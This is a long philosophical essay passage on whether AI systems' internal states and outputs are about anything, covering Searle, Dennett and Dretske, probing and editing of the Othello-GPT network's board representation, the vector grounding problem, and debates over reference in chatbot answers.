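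Dietrich and Searle agree that computation involves interpretation. Searle infers that computation isn't a natural feature of anything, while Dietrich infers that content is common. But if states have content only because theorists find it useful to interpret them, their aboutness again looks derived, this time from scientists rather than the drinks machine's owners. Dietrich could reply that all explanations, including those of photosynthesis, depend partly on what people find satisfactory. Still, a leaf would make sugar even if nobody had ever tried to explain it, and Searle wanted to know whether a computer's states would also have content if nobody had tried to explain them.

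Dietrich argues separately that symbols can mean something *to* a machine. To work out *x* + 1, a program has to look up what *x* stands for, say "6", and use that instead of the letter itself. The result depends on what *x* stands for, so Dietrich concludes that computers do more than respond to the shapes of symbols.

The machine's ability to look up *x* counts against the claim that a computer treats its symbols as if they stood for nothing. But it does little to show that those symbols could be about hamburgers, because the machine only finds another symbol. A library catalogue could direct us to another catalogue in the same way without either being about the world. Dietrich acknowledges that for the machine *x* stands for the numeral "6", not for the number we have in mind.

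Dietrich also uses the Chinese room against Searle. Searle supposes that the room gives answers as good as a Chinese speaker's, although it lacks intentionality. If so, Dietrich says, Searle has shown that intentionality is *useless*. Searle could answer that something can be real and worth having even if another process could produce the same behaviour. Dietrich suspects that what people really miss in computers is consciousness and a sense of self. He agrees that computers lack consciousness but thinks we should discuss it under its own name.

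### What the coin machine would need

Suppose somebody wants to improve the drinks machine until its state is about coins for the machine itself, and not only for its owners.

Better sensors, a memory or the ability to chat with customers would not convince Searle that the machine had original intentionality, as long as a program accounted for them all. He would require causal powers like the brain's. In later work he connected understanding closely with consciousness, and Terry Horgan concludes from the Chinese room that original intentionality requires conscious experience. On that view, the machine would have to consciously experience something when a coin drops in.

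Dretske thinks the machine would have to learn. If it had to pay for its own electricity with the coins it took, and gradually learned from its losses to reject slugs, one of its internal states would open the coin gate because of what that state had indicated about coins. The machine would then be using information in its own activity, though it need not be aware of anything.

Dennett would probably say that such a machine had beliefs about coins, since this would help us predict what it did. But he would not expect a moment when real aboutness replaced the borrowed kind. For Dietrich, the original machine may already have enough for aboutness, if we can explain what it does as computing. The interesting question for him is whether anything could make it conscious.

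An engineer could test whether the machine met Dretske's condition by training a second machine in which the same internal state occurred at random, whatever coin went in. If the state still came to open the gate, then what it indicated about coins wasn't why it came to do so in the first machine. Nobody can run a similar test of Searle's condition until somebody finds out which of the brain's powers produce aboutness.

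## A network trained on Othello: content inside a model

Engineers who build a drinks machine know what each of its internal states is for, but nobody knows this in advance about a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Its engineers choose a task and some examples, and training adjusts the connections until the output is good enough. If Dretske is right that learning can recruit a state and so give it a function, some states of a trained network might be about something even though nobody assigned them a meaning. Researchers can look for such states directly by recording everything that happens inside the network, changing one part and running it again.

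In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with a network they called Othello-GPT. It is the same type of network as the language models behind chatbots, but far smaller and trained only on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show what is on each square.

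The network received only lists of moves. Four discs fill the centre of the board at the start, leaving 60 squares where players can put a disc. Each square had a number, and a game was a string of these numbers, like a sentence in a language of 60 words. The network had to predict the next number. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that C4 is next to B4. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on championship games.

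After training on the random games, the network's first choice was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training. Li and colleagues trained another version on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This version chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on games that were not in its training data, so the network had not simply memorised games.

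### Reading the board and changing it

At each layer, the network's activity after a given move is a list of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to work out from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. A *linear* probe can only weight the numbers and add them up. A *nonlinear* probe has a small layer of its own and can combine them in more complicated ways. These were the lowest error rates at any layer:

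| | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Guessing "empty" for every square would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Probes made fewer errors than that even on an untrained network, because its activity still preserves some information about the moves.

A probe might be able to read the board even if the network doesn't use it, so Li and colleagues tested for use by altering the board inside the network. If the probe read a white disc on square E6, for example, they adjusted the network's activity until the probe read a black one, then let the network continue. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If the altered board had eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight choices and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves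 missing from them. Scored against the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it. On another thousand boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

In one example from Li and colleagues, the probe showed the altered square back in its original state one layer later, and they had to repeat the change at the following layers before it lasted.

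### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board from the network when it classified each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. It got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with 75 per cent when discs were classified as black or white. Li and colleagues had used black and white, and had concluded from the failure of their linear probes that the network encoded the board in a complicated way.

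The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine the state of the square with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

The simpler code also made the network easier to alter. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" on a given square to the network's activity, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

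More recent work has mostly confirmed these findings. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, though the networks could share a feature without any of them using it.

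### Did the probe find what the experimenters put in?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing something call out legal moves during your Othello game, then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game. Whoever laid out the seeds must have been keeping track of the board.

The comparison makes the discovery sound easier than it was. Anyone could see the grid of seeds, but finding the board in Othello-GPT required training a probe on the correct boards. The probe itself may have learned to compute the board from a scrambled record of the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises this doubt about the original nonlinear probes.

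Researchers had the same worry about probes for linguistic structure before the Othello work. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) discusses a remedy by Hewitt and Liang, who also trained their probes on a control task with arbitrary labels. If a probe does nearly as well on the control task, its success on the real task may show only how much the probe can learn by itself.

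For Othello, the comparison with an untrained network similarly suggests that the probe's accuracy depended on what the network had learned. The same kind of nonlinear probe got 25 per cent of squares wrong with the untrained network and under 2 per cent with the trained one. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" is stronger evidence, because it is too simple to compute which discs have changed colour.

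But some of a probe's accuracy may come from facts that are easy to read off the moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares a probe with a predictor that receives only simple facts about the input. For Othello, this predictor uses which player placed each disc and ignores all later changes of colour. It gets 80 per cent of squares right, while the linear probe for black and white gets 74 per cent, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network keeps track of those changes. For "mine" and "yours", the simple predictor gets 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent. So most of the information that the simple facts leave out is available in the network's activity.

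None of these controls shows that the network *uses* what the probe reads. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives an example where it doesn't. A linear probe could read the board from a single-layer Othello network, but altering the encoded board did not change the network's moves as it should have, though it did in a four-layer network.

The controls also don't determine what the experimenters should look for. Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network whether a disc had just changed colour, and altering that property affected the network's moves too. A probe that confirms one description fits can't rule out a better one that nobody has tried.

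### Information, use and error

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that activity in a language model represents something. Roughly, the activity must carry information about the thing, the model must use that information in some task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the thing.

**Information.** The first criterion is easy to meet on Dretske's strict definition. The moves and the rules together determine what is on the board, so given the list of moves, the state of the board has a probability of 1, as Dretske requires. If different games produce different activity in the network, that activity carries the information too, and this may well be true even of an untrained network. Since the moves already carry all the information about the board, training can only put it into a form that the later layers can use. Dretske similarly thought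 that recognising an apple takes more than receiving information about it.

A single direction in the activity, such as the one for "mine" on E6, is more like the fuel gauge. It is nearly always right, but the strict definition allows no errors. If the probe's mistakes were independent, a success rate of 99.6 per cent on each of 64 squares would mean that it got the whole board right only about 77 per cent of the time. We could say instead that the direction makes it much more probable that the disc is mine, which is all that Shea's theory requires of a correlation.

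The alterations are good evidence that the network uses the board to choose moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the research as showing that the network first updates its board and then predicts legal moves from it.

The network probably has more than one way of choosing moves, and one of them uses its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identifies all the legal moves at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. When few squares are left, a rough rule may be enough to find the legal ones. But altering the board representation still changed the moves late in the game, with an average of only 0.112 errors.

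If the network's internal state has the function of matching the board, it is wrong when it doesn't match. Training seems able to give the state this function. It strengthened connections that led to correct predictions, and using the state led the later layers to correct predictions because the state matched the board. Dretske's account of the hen fits this fairly well, except that the network's state developed at the same time as it came to control the moves.

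On this account, the state that Li and colleagues altered was wrong about E6, as the bacterium's magnets may be wrong when someone holds a bar magnet nearby. Errors that nobody had caused would be more convincing. The network trained on championship games chose an illegal move about 5 per cent of the time, which leaves plenty of cases to examine, though the average alone can't explain them. Suppose that, just before an illegal move, the probe reads a disc as the wrong colour, and the move would have been legal if the disc had been that colour. If this happened much more often than chance would explain, the network would be acting on a mistaken board. If the illegal moves had no connection with the board that the probe reads, they would look more like noise.

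*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of Harding's proposal. It argues that tying representation to a particular task makes our explanations less general. It also drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, because it holds that representing and misrepresenting explain nothing by themselves. The second objection is reasonable if we only want to know which activity explains a network's behaviour. But if we want to know whether that activity is about the board in a way that a track in the snow is not about a wolf, the possibility of error is one of the few differences we can test.

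### The board, or only the symbols?

A computer generated the 20 million random games without anyone placing a disc on a board. The network had no contact with discs or squares, so one might say that its states can only be about strings of numbers, and that we are the ones who connect those numbers to a board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that matching each number with a square requires a convention.

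We could choose a different convention. If people in a theatre's 64 seats swapped red hats for blue ones by the rules of Othello, the network's activity would match the hats as well as it matches the discs. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) acknowledge the general problem that a structural match between internal states and something outside is too easy to find to make the states about that thing.

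But the hats and the discs have the game position in common. Two people can play Othello by letter without a board, and writing "C4" is itself a move. So the network's states could be about the position even if no discs exist.

There is also a reason to deny that they are about the strings. No number in the list records that a disc changed colour, and lists with the moves in different orders can lead to the same position. These lists have the position in common, just as the various signs of a wolf have the wolf in common for Dretske's deer.

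Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively defend a similar view. The network's immediate function is to predict the next symbol. They argue that the most efficient way to do this is to learn the rules of the game, so the network acquires the further function of predicting legal moves. They regard a game as a small world with its own rules, separate from the notation people use to record it.

This works for Othello because the moves and the rules fully determine the position, whereas the rules of English don't determine facts such as where Paris is.

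### Places, truth and the person typing

Researchers who probe large language models have to deal with facts of that second kind. Garg applied his comparison to three well-known claims about these models. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that Meta's language model Llama-2 represents where places are. Marks and Tegmark had reported that language models represent whether a statement is true. Chen and colleagues had read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a model's activity.

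For each claim, Garg worked out how well one could do with only the letters and words of the text. The scores for places give the share of the variation in their coordinates that a predictor accounts for, and the others give the share of correct answers:

| What the probe reads | From the wording alone | From the model's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.61 | Well above this: across world and US places, probes close 63–77% of the gap to a perfect score |
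| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 in a smaller model, 0.36 in a larger one |
| Truth of translations, after training on comparisons of numbers | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Attributes of the user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

Place names reveal a good deal about where in the world a place is, so their wording alone predicts location well. Adding the model's activity improves these predictions a lot, but it brings no clear improvement for New York, where names often contain the borough or a street number. The result for users is not evidence either way, because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute in question, and a probe could succeed just by picking up the wording.

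A probe's success when trained and tested on number comparisons is weak evidence that the model represents truth, because the wording alone is enough to classify 97 to 99 per cent of the statements correctly. But a probe trained on number comparisons could also distinguish correct from incorrect translations between Spanish and English, although the two kinds of statement share almost no wording. Something in the model's activity must therefore differ between true and false statements on both subjects.

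The activity might track what a text is likely to assert rather than what is true, since people usually write the true versions of such simple statements. One could separate the two by using statements that most people get wrong. The scores also don't show that the model believes anything. Garg measured only what a probe can read, and says that his method doesn't test whether the model uses it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that complex probes may pick up features that the network doesn't use.

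### The vector grounding problem

Suppose researchers find a state that a language model uses whenever it answers questions about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what could make this state about the city. They start from an older puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. A language model works with *vectors*, or lists of numbers, instead of words, but relating vectors to each other seems no better at connecting them to the world.

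They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

- *Referential* grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it with representations in the senses or of movements.
- *Relational* grounding connects it with other words or concepts.
- *Communicative* grounding is the common understanding that speakers reach in conversation.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects it with a store of facts.

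Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, since the other kinds of grounding connect representations with more representations. By their account, a model doesn't solve it just by processing pictures. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, connects its vectors for words with its vectors for images, but Coelho Mollo and Millière find nothing in its training that would make either kind of vector about the world.

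They require two things for referential grounding: a causal connection that carries information and a history that provides a function. They think language models have the causal connection through us. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it from others, and a model's training text could connect the model with uranium in the same way.

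The function is supposed to come from *fine-tuning*, a later stage of training. People rank a model's answers, partly by how truthful they are, and further training makes highly ranked answers more likely. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this training gives the model the function of producing true statements, and the model misrepresents when it produces a false one.

But people can reward only what they take to be true, so fine-tuning favours answers they approve of, which are often but not always true. This leaves it unclear whether the model's function is to be truthful or to win approval. Defenders of functions face the same choice with the frog, which snaps at small dark things that are usually food. If we say the function is truthfulness because the companies wanted truth, then it comes from the makers' intentions, as a drinks machine's function does, and the model's aboutness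 again looks borrowed.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts for a different reason that fine-tuning matters so much. He thinks it mainly adjusts a model's output and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged, since earlier models without it showed similar abilities with meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a state can gain a function without changing, as the state of Dennett's drinks machine does when somebody in Panama puts it to use. But because fine-tuning rewards only a model's answers, showing that a particular internal state now has the function of representing Paris would require altering that state and seeing whether the answers changed to match, as Li and colleagues did with E6.

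More recent replies accept parts of the argument. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if a model's states are about anything, it is because people use words to refer to things, which leaves patterns in language that training turns into stable relations between numbers. On that view, any aboutness in a model's states depends on human aboutness, but not on anyone interpreting those states now.

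*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's states refer to things if this is no evidence that the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that it understands anything. They compare its states to cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, which may represent an edge without knowing anything about edges.

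## A name in a chatbot's answer: whether outputs mean anything

Someone asks a chatbot who Peano was, and its language model writes "Peano was a mathematician". Readers who know some logic will take this as a true sentence about Giuseppe Peano, an Italian who worked on the foundations of arithmetic. The sentence can be true of him only if "Peano" refers to him. Whether it does is a separate question from whether any state inside the model is about him. A name printed in a book can also refer to Peano, and nobody tries to explain that by examining the paper.

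Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants crawling over sand and happening to leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. He has said something about Peano, though it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The ants haven't said anything. Is a language model more like Luke or the ants?

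Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as a choice between three claims that can't all be true:

- What a chatbot writes is meaningful.
- Writing is meaningful only if whatever produced it intended to communicate something.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that chatbots write anything meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever now reject the claim that chatbots lack intentions, while Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that meaning requires intentions. Earlier in the debate, in 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that sees only text can't learn what the text means.

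### The argument that outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is short:

1. A word has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. What language models write therefore has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. They think most people would still judge Sita's statement false, because she meant the animal. Other words depend on intentions in less obvious ways. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall. If Sita says he is quite tall, her statement is true only if she is comparing him with other small children.

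"Peano" may seem to need less help, but they have a further argument that covers every word. A string of letters has meaning only by convention, and people could have adopted many different conventions. In Britain, "boot" can mean part of a car, while in Canada it means something to wear. Something must therefore connect each use of a word with one set of conventions, and they think the speaker's intentions do this. The speaker doesn't have to think about conventions, which many children couldn't explain. Her thought about Peano only has to lead her to say "Peano".

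For the second premise, they look at how models work. Before a model processes a text, a program cuts it into pieces called *tokens* and gives each piece a number. The program divides text for efficiency, not meaning, so it might cut "Peano" in two. It also gives "bat" the same number whether the word refers to the animal or to the piece of sports equipment. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that nothing in a language model registers that its numbers stand for words.

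They add that training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict them. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks of the two places, remembers which train connects them and says so. A model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers.

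The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, then adjusts its representation of each word to the words around it. As Schüle notes, it represents "play" differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". Stone and Stojnić describe how training could separate two senses of "racket". To predict the next words well, the model has to give "serve" a higher probability after one sense and "din" a higher probability after the other, so its representations of the two senses come to differ. A model could distinguish two people called Peano in the same way.

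Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that separating two patterns of use doesn't connect either of them with a flying mammal. They say that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But the same is true of a pattern of activity in Sita's brain, if we ignore how she acquired it and what she does with it. They assume that her concept of a bat has a definite content. Whatever gives it that content, they would need to show that nothing similar happens in a model.

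The point about training is not decisive either. The Othello network was also trained only to predict the next symbol, yet it came to use an internal state that matched the board.

Anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why chatbots are so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat can. On their view, nothing makes "bat" mean the animal in this answer, but readers take it that way because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. They can learn something true as a result, just as they could from a trail in the sand that happened to match the facts.

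### Where the information comes from

Cappelen and Dever once proposed a way for a model to refer without intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argued that philosophers had built theories of meaning around human beings and should remove the merely human features before applying those theories to machines.

In one of the theories that Cappelen and Dever adapted, a speaker's information about a person is like a file with a name on it. Luke's file on Peano might list him as Italian, as a mathematician and as the person who proved arithmetic incomplete. The last entry is false and derives from Gödel's work, but the name still refers to Peano if he is the main source of the information in the file. Cappelen and Dever concluded that a system can denote whatever is the *dominant causal source* of a set of information it received in training. On this view, a model's use of "Peano"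 refers to Peano if he is the main source of what the model received under that name.

One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's three answers to this proposal is that the model has no file. To have information about Peano, it would have to store that information, and they think its vectors store only facts about tokens.

They also object to leaving out the file and looking for the main source of the name itself, because millions of people are called Muhammad. If the model has a single vector for the name, that vector may have no dominant source. Or its dominant source may be a famous boxer, and then the name would refer to the boxer even when a chatbot was telling some other Muhammad his credit score.

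Their remaining answer is that everything has causes, and most effects don't represent their causes.

The objection about files depends on their second premise, so it won't persuade anyone who already doubts that premise. It is also hard to reconcile with Garg's finding that a model's activity reveals more about where places are than their names do. The example of the two Muhammads does count against the principle as Cappelen and Dever stated it, because they mentioned only information from training. But the chatbot presumably got the customer's name from a message or a bank record, and the customer is the source of that information. A principle that also covered what a model receives in conversation would give the right answer.

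The point about causes is harder to answer. Klima would deny it, since he thinks every effect is about its cause. Anyone else needs to explain why a model's vector represents anything at all, because the dominant source could determine only *which* man it represents.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen think the familiar theories of reference already apply to machines. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-line article stating that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The only thing he has learned about Peano is false, though it would be true of Gödel. Yet when Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. He refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, not because of his beliefs or any experience of the man.

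This is a form of *externalism*, the view that what our words refer to depends partly on things outside our heads. Hilary Putnam, one of its founders, used the example of someone who can't tell an elm from a beech. If this person points to an elm and says "This is a beech", they have said something false, because "beech" refers to beeches even when they use it.

The same one-line article could be part of a model's training text. Critics say that a model receives only the shapes of words, which can't determine what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words have a history, which can determine what they refer to even if the model has no access to it. They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't.

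The paper's last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen that shows text. He gradually learns to send sensible messages. When he writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, most people would say that he has referred to Peano. The example shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being with thoughts and wishes, and a sceptic will say that he can refer only because he has them.

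Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but argue that borrowing a name requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed it. To borrow it, he would have to intend to refer to the person the speaker meant. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but say it must be very slight, since small children can form it. They leave open whether a model could have one.

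Stone and Stojnić argue that even people don't need to intend the words they use. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The word still means rats, and in a quiz she would lose the point. Stone and Stojnić think a word's identity depends on which item the speaker's language system selected and where that item came from. On this view, the aardvark's name is a new word with an old spelling. A model, unlike wind on sand, also selects items that it learned from earlier uses, so its "Peano" is the ordinary name with its ordinary reference. They compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

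The slip shows that a speaker need not intend the particular word she says, but she still intended to speak English, so it doesn't show that something with no intentions at all could use words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't easily rely on that general intention, though, since they insist that it often isn't enough.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that people have been wrong to test models against theories of mental content, which explain how a thought can be about something. Words depend on a language that already exists, so a model could fail every test for thoughts and still write meaningful words. To show this, he applies two theories of language to models, Gareth Evans's account of naming practices and Millikan's teleosemantics.

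On Millikan's theory, words have functions much as a beaver's tail slap does. People keep using "Peano" because it helps them tell each other things about Peano. Roughly, a model that has learned to use the name in a way that serves this purpose produces more copies of it, with the same function. People use those copies to find out about Peano, which is a reason to count them as part of the same series, though one can doubt whether a machine's copies belong to it.

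### A library or a librarian

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) begins with the idea that a model is a technology for passing on what people have written. The sentences in a library are meaningful even though the library didn't compose them. If the wind blew a page about Shakespeare into a broken photocopier, the copies would still refer to him, because they derive from what the author wrote.

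Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and it is less clear how these could be copies. Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs:

- One program copies single words at random from a large collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning. But if "Shakespeare was born in 1564" ever came out, it would be an accident, and they deny that it would be a sentence.
- Another program takes a real sentence and replaces the name in it. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, but it means something, because the program preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence.

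They conclude that new text can inherit its meaning if its words come from meaningful text and the process that produces it preserves what holds those words together. For language models, they call what is preserved *intelligibility*. A model writes intelligible sentences because its training text was intelligible, and one trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to the statistics of a text. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but gives the words very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same connections and write the same strings. They conclude that the model isn't sensitive to what the words mean.

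But a photocopier would also print the same marks from an English* book as from an English one, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. The copies would mean different things because the books did. Externalists would say the same of the two models' outputs. The example shows that nothing inside the model determines which language its words belong to, but the model's history might still determine this.

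Lederman and Mahowald find a harder problem in names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference if nobody had used it for him before.

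Perhaps the reference comes from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **The people who rated answers during training.** They expect that models without this training could do the task too.
- **The model's creators.** Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy could refer.
- **Whoever wrote the request.** A random process might have produced it.
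- **The reader.** They find this the most promising, but a reader could understand marks left by the wind just as well.

It would be simpler to say that the model *intended* the name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald consider *interpretationism*, a view they associate with Dennett and Davidson. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives this view some chance of being right should take invented names as some evidence that models have intentions, though they don't try to prove the view itself.

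Stone and Stojnić reply that people can name someone without intending to. Suppose a friend playing the same game has Paul Barras in mind, another politician of the Revolution, but lists facts about Robespierre by mistake. They say the friend's text is still about Robespierre.

That is doubtful. Luke's only belief about Peano fits Gödel, but when he says "Peano" he still refers to Peano. By the same reasoning, the friend has said false things about Barras. If she revealed the answer at the end of the game, we would tell her that she had her facts wrong, not that she had been talking about someone else.

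Researchers could look inside the model for something that functions like having Barras in mind. If they found that its activity carried information about Robespierre before it wrote the first clue, and that altering this activity changed the clues to fit Barras, then the new name would have been attached to Robespierre from the start. If they found no such activity, the clues alone would have to determine whom the name refers to.

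### The model's own meaning, or borrowed?

The accounts give different answers about the name in "Peano was a mathematician":

| Account | What makes "Peano" refer to Peano | Whose meaning it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nothing does | Nobody's; readers supply a substitute |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The history of the name, if the model belongs to a community that uses it | Borrowed from the community |
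| *Making AI Intelligible* | Peano is the main source of the information | The system's own, though it came through human texts |
| Grindrod | The role of the name in an existing language | Borrowed from the language |
| Lederman and Mahowald | The word derives from meaningful human text | Borrowed, but perhaps the model's own for names it invents |
| Stone and Stojnić | The model selected a word that conventionally refers to him | The language's, whatever the model or its makers intend |

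Luke borrows his reference to Peano too, as does everyone who talks about Peano today. When Searle and Dennett argued over derived aboutness, their examples were things that people use or interpret, such as a drinks machine. But on most of these accounts, the chatbot's word would refer to Peano even if nobody read the answer.

The name "Peano" in a chatbot's answer doesn't get its meaning from the engineers either. Stone and Stojnić contrast chatbots with a bank's form letters, whose designers decided what the letters would say. Nobody at the company that built the chatbot decided that it would say anything about Peano.

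The difference between Luke and the model, if there is one, is that Luke also *believes* something about Peano.

### From a meaningful sentence to a mind

A photocopy is meaningful, and a photocopier has no mind. So getting from a meaningful sentence to a mind takes a further premise.

Some philosophers hold that words are meaningful only if there are intentions behind them. Anyone who accepts this requirement and is sure that chatbots write meaningful sentences must conclude that chatbots have intentions. In a 2025 book that Stone and Stojnić discuss, Cappelen and Dever defend a "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT is a linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans", with beliefs and desires. The meaning of "Peano" in a chatbot's answer would then be fully the model's own. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's intentions would be. Hattiangadi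 and Schoubye accept the same requirement but conclude that chatbots' words have no meaning, because chatbots have no intentions. Both inferences fail if the requirement is false.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons for attributing human qualities to chatbots and mostly finds them too weak. Cappelen and Dever observed that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that better conversation could simply make the illusion stronger.

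They also discuss Grindrod, who argues, on their account, that a model produces words by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world, and that the words therefore have truth conditions. Even if this is right, they say, Millikan's theory doesn't establish whether the model does the mapping *intentionally*, so it can't justify attributing mental properties to the model.

Grindrod can agree, since he already distinguished words from thoughts. But someone who wants to argue that the model has a mind can reply that Millikan also uses functions and mappings to explain what a frog's internal states are about, and she doesn't require the frog to do anything intentionally. If a model's internal states map onto the world, and training gave them the function of doing so, her theory seems to imply that those states are about things too, and not only the model's words. This reply needs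 evidence about the states, which a sentence about Peano doesn't provide. Even with that evidence, it wouldn't establish that the model intends or experiences anything.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models can't be morally responsible:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments is morally responsible.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to treat actions as one's own.
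3. Language models have neither.
4. Language models are therefore not morally responsible.

Searle uses "intrinsic" for what others call original intentionality. Keshet's example of derived intentionality is a thermometer. If it shows the wrong temperature, it is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. A language model calculates the probability of each token, and the software draws one at random. Keshet says this draw isn't a choice, because nothing in the system endorses the result. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding.

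Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. But engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, as he mentions, and he wouldn't say that the model then chooses. So his case depends on the claim that models lack intrinsic intentionality. He supports this claim with Searle's argument about symbols and the fact that training rewards statistical patterns, not truth. But natural selection didn't reward truth as such either, and our brain states are still about things.

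Keshet considers *functionalism*, the view that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role. He replies that the right inputs and outputs don't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also consider how states inside the system affect one another, so two systems with the same behaviour could differ in what they think. His reply works better against someone who judges a chatbot only by its answers.

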